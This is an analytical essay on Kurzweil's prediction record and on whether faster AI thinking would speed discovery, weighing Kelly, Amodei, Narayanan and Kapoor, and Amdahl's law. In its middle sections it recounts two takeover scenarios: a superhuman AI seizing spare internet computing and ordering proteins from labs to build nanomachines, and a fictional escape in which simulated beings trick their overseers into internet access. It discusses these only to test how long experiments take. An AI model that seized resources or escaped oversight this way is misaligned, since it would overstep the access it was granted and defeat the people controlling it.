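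He also interpreted some predictions generously. He had predicted that people would commonly have computers embedded in clothing and jewellery, such as rings and earrings. He marked this correct partly because people carried devices in their shirt pockets and pinned iPods to their blouses. He had also predicted that a typical person would have at least a dozen networked computers on and around the body. He marked this essentially correct after counting the printer on a desk, and added that multi-core processors would soon push the total past a dozen.

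Some of his defences are stronger. In the 1990s he predicted that a top supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009. The fastest machine in 2010 was nearly eight times slower, but IBM was already building one of the predicted speed for 2012. Three years is a small error for a forecast of raw computing speed made that far ahead.

The percentage also depends on how one divides the book into predictions. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* gives an earlier count, in which Kurzweil found 108 predictions in the same book and marked 89 as entirely correct and 13 as essentially correct, or 94 per cent in total. The same prediction can also be counted as right or wrong. Kurzweil told Fortune (2017) that his prediction of self-driving cars by 2009 had not come true, whereas Metatrends lists self-driving cars among the things he got right.

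### What independent graders found

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, organised two independent assessments through LessWrong, an online forum. For the first, he divided the book's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each on a five-point scale from true to false. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) reports separate results for nine volunteers who answered his call and for a second group from Youtopia, a site that awards points for volunteer work.

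In 2020, he had 34 volunteers judge 105 statements about 2019 from the same book. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reported that the volunteers rated 52 per cent plainly false and 12 per cent plainly true. The table combines the plain and weak ratings.

| Graders | Forecasts for | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 46% |
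| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 67% |

Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very bad at assessing his own predictions. He considered even 30 per cent much better than chance, because the predictions were specific claims rather than answers to yes-or-no questions. But he had no way to calculate what chance would produce, and nobody had asked other well-informed people in 1999 to make the same forecasts, so it is hard to say how much better Kurzweil did than his contemporaries would have.

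The percentages are also less precise than they look. If the 172 statements were independent, the standard error on a score of 42 per cent would be about 4 points. But many depend on the same technology, so one failure can make several statements false. If they formed only 30 independent groups, the standard error would be about 9 points. Some statements were much easier to get right than others. The book predicted intelligent roads for long-distance travel and added that local roads would remain conventional. One volunteer marked the first part false and the second true, which gave Kurzweil credit for predicting no change.

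The choice of graders matters more than either problem. The two groups of volunteers gave the same forecasts scores that differed by 12 points, and Kurzweil's own score of 86 per cent is more than 40 points above the higher of the two. Volunteers might not have known about a product that already existed, and Kurzweil had an interest in a good result. The assessments show that his score is not a neutral measure of his accuracy. They also suggest that he did worse over twenty years than over ten, although the graders and the statements changed between the two assessments.

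### Which predictions failed

If physical experiments hold technology back, Kurzweil's predictions should have been more accurate for computing than for medicine, materials and transport. Armstrong reported overall totals, not scores by field, so the evidence is individual cases and readers' impressions. One reader who had graded the earlier predictions commented under Armstrong's post that Kurzweil tended to overestimate changes in hardware and biology but did much better on software, and that this was even truer of the forecasts for 2019.

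In the 1980s Kurzweil predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and one did in 1997. His predictions about speech recognition and automatic translation also came true, though some took about a decade longer than he expected. In materials, he forecast that carbon nanotubes would be common in computer circuits by 2019, but manufacturers still use silicon. In transport, neither intelligent roads nor self-driving cars arrived when he predicted. In medicine, he expected doctors and patients to widely use technology that transmits touch over a distance, but every volunteer who rated that prediction called it false.

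Kurzweil told Science Friday that self-driving cars were delayed partly because "we don't want any accidents". That explanation comes close to his critics' argument that progress must wait for experiments. Better software can shorten the delay, but developers still have to find out how cars behave on real roads.

Other failures had less to do with testing. The volunteers unanimously judged five of the statements about 2019 false, and all five concerned virtual reality or devices that simulate touch. Although these are physical products, a company can build and try out a headset in far less time than a drug trial takes, so technical difficulty, price and lack of demand are more likely explanations. Kurzweil also predicted that most meetings would take place remotely by 2019. The technology was ready, but most people preferred to meet in person until the pandemic of 2020.

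Kurzweil's own theory also predicts this pattern, since the law of accelerating returns covers only information technologies. In his 2010 review, he gave men's razors as an example of a product outside the law, but argued that medicine had recently become an information technology because researchers could now design treatments on computers and test them on biological simulators. If he is right, his record in computing is a guide to his medical forecasts, but if researchers still have to test the treatments on patients, his record in transport may be a better guide. There are too few graded medical examples to tell which record applies.

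The 2029 forecast is in the field where Kurzweil has done best, so his overall score on his predictions for 2019 probably understates its chances. If all his dates were ten years too early, human-level AI would arrive in 2039. If everything took twice as long as he expected, it would arrive in 2059, sixty years after 1999 instead of thirty. The 2026 test results make both dates look late for a machine that can pass as human in conversation, but they are less informative about dates that depend on medicine.

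### Dates within a lifetime

Some critics suspect that futurists choose dates they can hope to live to see. Kevin Kelly called this the Maes–Garreau law, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. Kurzweil, born in 1948, looks like a good example. He will be 81 in 2029 and would be 97 in 2045. He told *The Guardian* that his first plan is to stay alive, and that he takes about 80 pills a day.

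Armstrong and Sotala tested whether forecasters tend to place human-level AI just before their own deaths. They compared 95 dated predictions with how long each forecaster could expect to live, and found no sign of this tendency. More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, whatever the forecaster's age. Kurzweil's 1999 forecast put it thirty years away, outside that range.

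Even if Kurzweil hoped to see the Singularity, that would not make his date wrong. Anyone can check his computing figures, but his hopes could have had more influence on choices the figures leave open, such as the billionfold threshold that produced 2045. That date is also beyond a normal lifespan for someone his age, so he would probably need his medical forecasts to come true to see it.

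## Whether faster thinking brings faster technology

Kurzweil's medical forecasts rest on an argument that he shares with many people who expect an intelligence explosion. It has three premises:

1. Machine minds can become far faster, more numerous and better than human minds.
2. A shortage of thinking is what mostly limits discovery.
3. Researchers can shorten the steps that are not thinking, run them in parallel or avoid them.

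The conclusion is that technology will speed up about as much as thought does. Even Kevin Kelly accepts that AI will speed up technology, but this claim is much stronger. If a one-year project consists of nine months of thinking and three months of experiments, instant thinking makes it four times faster, and any further gain has to come from spending less time on experiments. For the project to go a thousand times faster, all of it, including the experiments, would have to fit into about nine hours.

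### The case for the premises

Kurzweil supports the premise about machine minds by comparing neurons, which work at hundreds of cycles per second, with computer chips, which work at billions. *Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly that its author shared on LessWrong, uses 200 for neurons and two billion for chips, a ratio of ten million. A mind ten million times faster than a human one could do 2,700 years of thinking in less than two and a half hours.

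The essay reprints a list of other advantages from a paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. Neurons fire so slowly that a brain cannot quickly do a calculation that needs more than about 100 sequential steps, whereas a computer can. People can also copy a trained AI, including everything it has learned, while every human expert has to learn from scratch.

Comparing clock speeds exaggerates a machine's advantage over a brain, because a chip needs many operations to do the work of a brain. Kurzweil puts one brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, so a mind running ten million times faster would need 2 × 10²³. The hardware would cost about $2 billion at the price he expected for the early 2030s. The same hardware could instead run ten million minds at human speed, but they would help only with work they could divide among themselves. *Think Twice* exaggerates further when it says a superintelligence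 would have decades of thought in the time one neuron takes to fire. If a neuron fires 200 times per second and the superintelligence thinks ten million times faster than a brain, it would have about 14 hours.

Minds may not improve in proportion to computing, either. In a message Kelly published in 2017, Kurzweil wrote that AI improves by levels, and that each new level takes an exponential increase in computing and in the complexity of the algorithms. If every level needed ten times as much computing as the last, a billionfold increase would add nine levels. That might still be a large improvement. Most of the dispute is about the other two premises.

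The best evidence that thinking limits discovery is that people could have made many discoveries earlier. *Think Twice* points out that the ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, yet the first recorded flight came in 1783. Craftsmen were making lenses at least 2,700 years ago, but nobody saw cells through a microscope until the seventeenth century. A balloon looks obvious in hindsight, though, and the age of the oldest lens does not show when somebody could have ground one good enough for a microscope. Still, it is plausible that people could now make some discoveries just by putting known facts together.

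In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Loosemore (2011) argues that companies complain that good researchers are scarce and expensive, but not that nature limits how fast they can run experiments. He thinks it would be a strange coincidence if the world had reached the limits of scientific talent and experimental speed at the same time. He expects that if there were twice as many scientists, some would find faster ways to run experiments.

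Loosemore is probably right that experiments can get faster, but his argument doesn't establish by how much. A laboratory pays for both researchers and experiments, and a high price for one doesn't make the other plentiful. He also suggests that an AI a thousand times more intelligent than people might deliver a thousand years of science and technology in one year. This assumes that the speed of physical experiments doesn't become a significant factor, which his opponents dispute.

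To support the premise that experiments can be shortened, Loosemore gives the example of growing a silicon crystal to study how chips form. Instead of waiting for the crystal, a cleverer experimenter might get the same information from tiny experiments that finish sooner. He accepts that this may not always work, because some crucial experiments may be impossible to divide into shorter ones.

In *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his blog The Technium, Kelly quotes a more ambitious example, an early scenario in which a newly superhuman AI takes over the internet's unused computing power within hours. A few hours later, it has worked out how artificial proteins fold, and it emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories that make short proteins. A courier delivers the proteins two days later. When somebody mixes them together, they assemble themselves into a tiny, sound-controlled device that can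 build more advanced devices.

The AI in this scenario doesn't need its own laboratory because it buys what it needs from existing suppliers. But two days are enough only if the first design works. If a hundred designs failed one after another, with a two-day wait for each order, the project would take about seven months, which would still be very fast. If each experiment took a year, a hundred rounds would take a century. The scenario is fast largely because it involves a problem that can be studied with quick experiments.

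### Kelly's attack on thinkism

Kelly imagines that people recognise a superhuman AI on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and says "not much" would happen the next day. He thinks people who expect an instant Singularity confuse intelligence with work. As an example of thinkism, he quotes the essay *Why Work Toward the Singularity*, which said that even humans could probably solve the difficulties if they had hundreds of years to think.

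Kelly's main objection is that scientists don't yet have the data. He argues that nobody could discover how cells age by reading and thinking about all the scientific literature, or design a working fusion reactor in a day by thinking about past experiments on fission. Researchers need new experiments to form the right hypothesis, and Kelly added in 2017 that the results often contradict one another, so more experiments have to follow.

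Some of these experiments need instruments that take years to build. Kelly claims that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, a machine that smashes particles together at high speed. Experiments on living things are limited by the speed of cell metabolism, so most take days, months or years, however quickly the experimenter thinks.

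Kelly argues that simulating an atom or a cell on a computer would not remove the wait, because somebody would have to test the simulation against the real thing, and the test would take as long as the real process. In his 2017 essay, he added that a simulation can run faster than its subject only by leaving something out. He argued that a complete model of every molecule in a human body would run more slowly than the body does. He thinks simulations can help researchers pick out promising ideas, but that researchers still have to test those ideas in reality.

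A model can leave things out and still predict accurately. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead with models that ignore almost everything about the Moon except its motion. In a comment on a later reprint of *Thinkism*, one reader objected that economists, biologists and astrophysicists already work with detailed digital copies of parts of the world, and that experimenting on such a copy is itself a kind of thinking. The disagreement is then about which details a model needs. Astronomers know which ones matter for eclipses because they have checked their predictions many times, but biologists mostly don't know yet which ones matter for a new drug in an ageing body. Finding out requires the slow comparisons that Kelly describes.

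Kelly concedes that he sees nothing in the universe or in human minds that would prevent people from building a machine as smart as themselves, and in 2008 he thought a smarter one might well appear before 2045. He has no doubt that such a machine could accelerate science, and he expects it to ask questions no human would ask. By 2017, he had also said that he could be wrong and that the chance of some kind of AI singularity was above zero, though he considered it very unlikely.

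Kelly's essay argues against instant progress, so it weakens Kurzweil's timetable less than its tone suggests. Kurzweil's dates leave sixteen years for experiments between human-level AI and the Singularity. Kelly gives good reasons to reject the two-day scenario, but he doesn't estimate how many years the necessary experiments would take.

### Learning more from less data

A few months before Kelly's essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky published *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story about how much a strong reasoner could learn from very little data. In the story, the average person has an IQ of 140 by today's standards, and scientists as able as Einstein are common. One night, stars begin to change in brightness, one each second, and the changes form a message. It stops after 4,194,304 bits, about a month and a half later.

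People spend ten years analysing the message, and two theories survive. One treats the message as a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other as a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change according to fixed rules. Then a second picture begins to arrive. Its first 128 bits fit the five-dimensional theory and look nothing like what the automaton theory predicted. A third picture, ten years later, forces a major revision of the physics, but the next few look much as people expect.

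Eventually the humans conclude that aliens are running their universe as a simulation. They trick the aliens into giving them internet access, read a few alien physics papers and work out the aliens' equivalent of protein folding. They then persuade an unsuspecting alien to mix vials that arrive by mail, and the contents assemble themselves into nanomachines. The plan takes half a billion years for the humans and three days for the aliens, so the humans think about sixty billion times faster.

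Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a minute part of the information available to him. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. It might still consider Newton's theory more likely, but it would take Einstein's seriously.

A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in 2023 that the video wouldn't contain the necessary evidence. According to Newton, two apples attract each other, but a video of them falling shows them moving downwards side by side. If each weighs 100 grams and they are half a metre apart, the attraction is about three trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. To measure such a small force, Henry Cavendish had to use a 160-kilogram ball, a specially made balance and an enclosure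 that kept out the wind. Choosing between Newton's theory and Einstein's requires even finer observations, such as a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century.

The video would also fit many other theories. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. To explain the video with Newton's theory, the AI would have to assume that something about 10²⁵ times heavier than the apple lay out of view, which is far from the simplest explanation. titotal illustrates the article with pictures of an apple and of grass, then reveals that both are computer graphics made by programs that include neither theory of gravity.

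Yudkowsky claimed only that the AI would consider general relativity, and titotal's reply doesn't rule that out. Mathematicians can invent theories without data, but a theory is of little use to an engineer until the right observations show that it is true, or at least truer than its rivals. In Yudkowsky's own story, a civilisation of geniuses could not decide between two theories after ten years of thought, but could do so almost at once with 128 new bits of data. The humans also take over the world with the help of experiments the aliens had already done and laboratories the aliens had built.

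The same distinction applies to an example in *Think Twice*, a study in which half the participants recognised Napoleon from a portrait of only 6 by 7 pixels, or about 168 bits of information. This was enough to pick out his face among many because the participants had seen it before, but they could not have learned what an unfamiliar face looked like from so little information. Similarly, an AI that knew a lot of biology might need only a few measurements to tell which of several known processes was at work, but far more to discover a new one.

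### Choosing better experiments

A strong reasoner could also save time by choosing its experiments well. Yudkowsky mentions a theoretical limit on this saving. On average, a yes-or-no result can eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, so an experimenter can distinguish at most 2ⁿ possibilities after *n* results.

Suppose there are a thousand equally likely explanations for a disease. A researcher who tests them one by one might need 999 experiments. An ideal researcher would design each experiment to eliminate half of the remaining explanations and finish in ten, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. *Think Twice* guesses that a higher intelligence might need only ten experiments where a lesser one needs a thousand, which matches this ideal. Real experiments rarely split the possibilities in half. Their results are also noisy, and the right explanation may not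 be on the list.

If each experiment takes a year and they run one after another, the ideal researcher finishes in ten years instead of 999. An ideal researcher could even get the answer in one year by numbering the explanations in binary and running all ten experiments at once, with each designed to determine one digit of the correct explanation's number. But an ordinary researcher with a large enough laboratory could also get the answer in a year by running all 999 experiments at once. Choosing better experiments reduces the number of experiments and rounds needed, but it doesn't shorten a single round.

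Current AI systems are still some way from ideal. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) reports a test by ARIA, a British research funding agency. Its staff built a system called Albert from language models and placed it in five simulated worlds, each with about five invented laws that differ from those of real science. Albert had up to 24 hours to choose experiments, run them on simulated instruments and state the laws.

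Albert found all five laws of the chemistry world with GPT-5.5 but only two with Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the world about cause and effect, it found every law with Gemini and missed one with GPT-5.5. In ecology, genetics and physics, it found no more than three of the five with either model. ARIA scored generously, counting the best of three attempts and not penalising wrong laws. Even so, scores had risen sharply over about six months.

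In these worlds, Albert never had to wait for a cell to grow or a machine to arrive, but it still missed many of the laws. So when experiments are quick, the quality of thinking can be the main limit for today's AI, as stated in the second premise. A better AI would presumably find more of the laws, but in a real laboratory it would spend a larger share of its time waiting as its thinking improved.

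### Faster, smaller and more numerous experiments

*Think Twice* also describes ways to speed up the experiments themselves. One is to run many at once. The essay cites a machine that tests 1,536 chemical compounds simultaneously, using only 23 nanolitres of each, and the author imagines warehouses full of such machines. They could run many more experiments in the same time, but each test would still last as long as the reaction inside it.

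Another way to save time is to make experiments smaller. Instead of dropping weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa, a physicist could drop a cell-sized grain of diamond inside a microscopic vacuum chamber. An object falls a height *h* in √(2*h*/*g*) seconds, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, so a drop of 56 metres takes about 3.4 seconds and a drop of one millimetre takes about 0.014. Shrinking an experiment speeds up many processes in physics and chemistry, but a small sample of human cells does not age faster than a large one.

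Biologists can save time by studying short-lived animals or, as *Think Twice* suggests, by building chemical networks that imitate a cell and run faster. They then need to know the model's predictive validity, meaning how well its results predict results in people. A fast model whose predictions are often wrong can waste more time than it saves, because researchers may follow up many treatments that don't work.

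*Think Twice* cites the Second World War as evidence that these methods can together speed up innovation. In about six years, it says, engineers produced radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers. The author guesses that innovation ran three or four times faster than before the war and credits larger budgets, more scientists, harder work and closer collaboration. An AI could use all these methods too, since it could copy itself, work without rest and share results instantly. But crash programmes also depend on physical resources. The Manhattan Project had to build enormous plants to produce uranium and plutonium before it could test a bomb. And even if the guess is right, a factor of three or four is tiny beside the ten-millionfold speed-up in thinking that the essay expects.

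### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes a position between Kelly and Yudkowsky in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and hiring more pilots does little good once it has run out of planes. Amodei applies this to intelligence by asking how much being smarter helps with a particular task and what becomes scarce when intelligence is plentiful. He calls the benefit of a little more intelligence the "marginal returns to intelligence" and expects it to diminish as AI improves.

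Dario Amodei defines "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and he repeats this definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He imagines millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and calls them a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

*Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator based on the essay, summarises the five factors that he thinks would hold such a country back:

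- Experiments take real time.
- Some problems need new data that nobody can produce instantly.
- Some systems are complex by nature.
- People may resist a change, or the work may be impossible without them.
- The laws of physics set hard limits.

Kelly had already raised the first two points. Complexity is a different obstacle, because a reasoner with plenty of data can still fail. In weather forecasting, for example, small errors in measuring today's weather grow until the forecast is useless, so a much smarter forecaster can predict only a little further ahead. Human resistance is different again, since it can delay a technology that already works.

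Some of these limits would also last longer than others. However intelligent an AI is, it cannot send a signal faster than light, but it might design a faster instrument, collect the missing data or persuade a government to change a rule. A limit that holds in the first year after powerful AI arrives might be much weaker in the tenth, though it is hard to predict which limits will weaken.

In a passage reprinted in e-Discovery Team's *Dario Amodei's Vision*, Amodei nevertheless predicts that AI will compress the progress human biologists would have made in 50 to 100 years into 5 to 10 years. He calls this tenfold acceleration the "compressed 21st century".

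This forecast contradicts the claim that technology speeds up about as much as thought. A million copies of an AI that each think ten times as fast as a person do as much thinking as ten million people, yet Amodei expects biology to progress only ten times faster. His forecast would still fit Kurzweil's timeline fairly well. If powerful AI arrived in 2029 and immediately made progress in biology ten times faster, the sixteen years to 2045 would bring as much progress as human biologists would make in 160 years.

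The factor of ten is a judgement that nobody has been able to test. It is also an average, so it could be right for biology as a whole without holding for every part of it. Biologists might identify the causes of a disease a hundred times faster but still need twenty years to find out whether a treatment works for that long.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's slower view

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the book *AI Snake Oil*, expect slower change than Amodei does. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet. A course page from Aalborg University summarises their view that AI will transform society gradually, over decades. Kelly is mainly concerned with how scientists make discoveries, while Narayanan and Kapoor are more concerned with the later stage, when people have to turn a discovery into a product and learn to use it.

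*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes a long chain of causes between better AI and its effects on society. Benefits and harms come when people deploy AI, not when a company develops it. The guide argues that this would remain true even if AI learned to improve itself, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the AI system.

Narayanan's slides for the World Bank give some early figures. About 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. He lists the corresponding increase in labour productivity as 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI made those hours about a quarter more productive. A widely adopted technology can therefore have a small effect if people use it for only a little of their work.

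Slow adoption can also slow invention. Narayanan argues that developers have already used most of what AI can learn from the internet, so it now has to learn by doing. Developers can't find out where a system fails until people use it, but people are reluctant to rely on it until it stops failing. He says self-driving cars took decades for this reason. He also compares AI with electricity in factories, where owners had to reorganise their businesses to benefit.

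*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, accepts that the effects of AI may be gradual at first, but objects that this doesn't make AI continuous with earlier technologies, and so doesn't make it normal. This is a fair objection to using electricity as a guide to speed. Factory owners had to reorganise for electricity themselves, whereas a sufficiently capable AI could do much of the planning. But it could not give people reasons to trust a new machine before anyone had seen it work.

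The speed of adoption also varies between fields. A company can install new software on millions of computers overnight, but a hospital has to train staff and satisfy regulators first. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore weakest for research inside AI companies, which can use their own systems as soon as they work, and stronger for Kurzweil's brain implants, which would need surgeons, regulatory approval and willing patients.

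### Mathematics

The argument that faster thinking brings faster progress should be strongest in mathematics, since a proof needs no laboratory. Suppose an AI wrote 720 manuscripts in a week. It might write some of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, but the other manuscripts could contain errors.

The AI would therefore not yet have produced 720 new theorems. If a specialist needed a month to check each manuscript, checking all 720 would take 60 years of working time. Writing proofs would have become easy, and human checking would be the bottleneck.

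Checking a mathematical proof takes thought rather than experiments, so machines can take over much of it. Burtsev, He and colleagues write in *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics* (2026) that software can now go through proofs line by line and catch errors that would once have taken people months to find. It can also search systematically for counterexamples to a conjecture. Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement in Lean means the same as the theorem in the manuscript, but that doesn't require an experiment either. If faster thinking speeds up every step, including the checking, mathematics can speed up about as much as thought does.

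Faster mathematics would do much less for technology. A new theorem might improve encryption or airflow simulations, but engineers would still have to build something and test it. Most theorems never have such a use. Mathematics supports the argument for problems that thinking alone can solve, but it doesn't show how many of the problems Kurzweil wants to solve are of that kind.

### Particle physics

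Kelly uses particle physics as his example of a field where thinking is useless without an instrument. But he goes too far in claiming that much smarter physicists would learn nothing new without a collider. They might notice something in data from past experiments that everyone else had missed, or find a theory that explained known results better. For example, astronomers had known about the drift in Mercury's orbit for decades before Einstein found a theory that explained it in 1915.

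Physicists needed an experiment to confirm that the Higgs boson exists. Theorists predicted the particle in 1964, but physicists did not confirm it until 2012, using the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. Faster thinking in 1964 would have shortened the 48-year wait only if it had also helped people design, pay for and build the collider sooner. Physicists could not have used a simulation instead, because they would have had to decide beforehand whether to include the particle, and its existence was what they wanted to test.

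*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests a way to tell whether ideas or experiments are now the bottleneck in fundamental physics. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training an AI only on what physicists knew in 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity. Researchers could also test AI in artificial worlds with hidden laws, as ARIA did. If an AI passed both tests but found no comparable theory of the real universe, the paper argues, the remaining theories might be too complex to find or impossible to test with present experiments.

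ARIA's results don't support that conclusion yet, because no model found all the laws of its physics world. An AI's failure to find new physics could still be a failure of thinking. If that changes, Kelly's argument will be stronger in particle physics than in most fields, because building another collider is far harder than buying another laboratory robot.

### Human ageing

Kurzweil's personal plan depends on progress against ageing. Kelly thinks this will take many generations of experiments on living organisms. *Think Twice* replies that scientists may not need to understand the ageing cell completely. They might only have to repair the damage faster than it builds up, and present knowledge may even be enough to develop the treatments. If so, an AI could perhaps design a treatment by thinking alone, but researchers would still have to test whether it worked.

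A large effect would show up fairly soon. If 2 per cent of 70-year-olds die each year and a treatment halves the risk, about 100 of 10,000 treated volunteers of that age would die in the first year, compared with about 200 of 10,000 untreated ones. That difference is far too large to be chance. With enough volunteers, researchers would not have to wait for everyone to grow old, but they would not yet know whether the benefit lasted or whether the treatment caused harm much later.

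A strong reasoner could get some help from existing data. Scientists have followed some groups of people for decades, and their medical records might contain early signs of how long a person will live. A treatment that improved those signs would look promising within months. However, a sign that predicts survival in untreated people may stop doing so once a drug changes it, because the drug may not affect the underlying condition. Researchers can rule this out only by following people who have taken the drug.

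Kurzweil hopes that each treatment will keep him alive until a better one arrives, so his plan doesn't require testing each one over a lifetime. He could start a treatment after a short trial and switch later. People who did this would accept the risk of slow side effects. Faster thinking might help them predict those effects, but if a treatment introduced in 2035 did harm that took twenty years to appear, they still wouldn't observe it until 2055.

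## How far one slow step limits the whole

In 1967, the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a program that they can share. The rest takes as long as before, so it soon accounts for most of the running time. This reasoning, now called Amdahl's law, also applies to a research project in which thinking gets faster but experiments do not.

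### Amdahl's law

Suppose a project takes one unit of time, of which a share *s* is thinking. Everything else takes 1 − *s*. If thinking becomes *k* times faster, it takes only *s*/*k*, and the whole project takes (1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*. Dividing the old time by the new one gives the speed-up:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

If thinking makes up a share *s* of a project and becomes *k* times faster, the speed-up of the whole project approaches 1/(1 − *s*) as *k* grows. When thinking becomes a million times faster, a project that is 20 per cent thinking goes 1.25 times faster, one that is 90 per cent thinking goes 10 times faster, and one that is 99 per cent thinking goes 100 times faster. For the whole project to go a thousand times faster, about 99.9 per cent of it must be thinking.

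Most of the gain comes from the first increases in thinking speed. If thinking takes up 90 per cent of a project, thinking ten times faster makes the whole project 5.3 times faster, and thinking a hundred times faster makes it 9.2 times faster. Thinking a million times faster makes it only about 10 times faster. By this arithmetic, fairly modest AI would deliver most of the benefit, and the far larger minds that Kurzweil expects would add little unless they also changed the rest of the project.

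Robb Lutton, whose company sold image-processing software to the printing industry, described a similar limit in a comment on the economist John Quiggin's blog post about Kurzweil, *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005). Lutton wrote that his company's jobs had doubled in speed about once a decade, not every two years, because memory and disks had improved more slowly than processors. He added that the biggest gains had come from better software.

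Lutton's last point shows how a project can exceed Amdahl's limit. The formula holds only if the other steps stay the same, but researchers chose those steps when thinking was slow, and they might choose different ones if it became fast. Suppose a project requires ten months of thinking and ten month-long rounds of experiments. Instant thinking would cut it from twenty months to ten. If better planning also reduced the ten rounds to two, the project would take two months.

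### How easily thinking replaces experiments

Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function, a formula for the output that given amounts of each input produce. One common version is the constant-elasticity function:

*Y* = (*aT*^ρ + (1 − *a*)*E*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

- *Y* is research output, such as the number of useful discoveries per year.
- *T* is the amount of thinking done per year, and *E* is the number of experiments completed per year. *Y*, *T* and *E* all equal 1 today.
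- *a* is the weight on thinking, between 0 and 1. Starting from today's amounts, 1 per cent more thinking raises output by about *a* per cent.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces the other. If experiments become 1 per cent more expensive relative to thinking, a laboratory that wants the cheapest mix raises its ratio of thinking to experiments by about σ per cent.
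- ρ is shorthand that keeps the formula compact. It is negative when σ is below 1.

If the elasticity of substitution is zero, thinking and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions, like Amodei's planes and pilots. If it is very high, a laboratory can replace almost all of its experiments with more thinking.

If both inputs have equal weight, experiments stay at today's level and σ is below 1, output has a cap. As thinking grows without limit, *T*^ρ shrinks to zero and output approaches 2^(σ/(1 − σ)). The table compares this cap with the output from a millionfold increase in thinking.

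| Elasticity of substitution | Output with a million times more thinking | Output with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 | 1,000 | no cap |
| 2 | about 250,000 | no cap |

When the elasticity is 0.5, the function becomes 1/((1 − *a*) + *a*/*T*), which is Amdahl's law with *a* as the share of thinking and *T* as its speed. People who expect faster thinking to transform technology are in effect assuming a higher elasticity. Amodei's forecast that biology will progress ten times faster requires an elasticity of at least 0.77 if the weights are equal and the number of experiments is fixed.

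If laboratories could also run more experiments, a lower elasticity would be enough. Multiplying both inputs by ten multiplies output by ten, so if output is capped at 2 with today's number of experiments, it is capped at 20 with ten times as many. But *E* counts experiments per year, so the function describes throughput and ignores the time needed for steps that must happen one after another.

The dispute therefore depends heavily on the elasticity, which is very hard to measure. If a laboratory doubled its thinking but ran the same number of experiments, its output would rise by 39 per cent with an elasticity of 0.8 and by 40 per cent with an elasticity of 0.9. Few studies could detect a difference of one percentage point, yet the cap is 16 at the lower elasticity and 512 at the higher. The elasticity may also change over time, since researchers would presumably replace the easiest experiments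 first. Even for AI laboratories, the few existing estimates fall on both sides of 1.

### When code became cheap

In software, researchers can measure how much of a speed-up in one step reaches the finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week one year earlier.

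The study covers three generations of coding tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents write and edit code under supervision, and autonomous agents complete whole tasks alone. The researchers measured output at successive stages of production, including commits (saved bundles of related changes), pull requests (proposals to add changes to the main project after a review), and releases (numbered versions packaged for users).

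| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | All three generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | about +1,630% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | about +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | +30% |

The last column sums the effects the researchers estimated separately for each generation. Autonomous agents add nothing to its figure for releases because they cannot publish a release themselves.

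Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a chain of constant-elasticity functions, in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. The autocomplete results fit best with a weight of 0.75 on the previous stage and an elasticity of 0.25, well below the value at which Amdahl's law applies. With those numbers, an unlimited supply of code would raise output at the next stage by 59 per cent, and releases, five stages above code-writing, by only about 9 per cent. The measured increase with autocomplete was 10 per cent, so developers may already have gained about as much as they can from faster code-writing alone.

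Interactive agents raised the number of commits and pull requests by far more than the model predicts for a tool that only writes code, because they also helped with later stages. This gets around Amdahl's limit in the same way as redesigning a project. Each new generation of tools handles more of the stages, and the bottleneck moves towards those that people still have to do.

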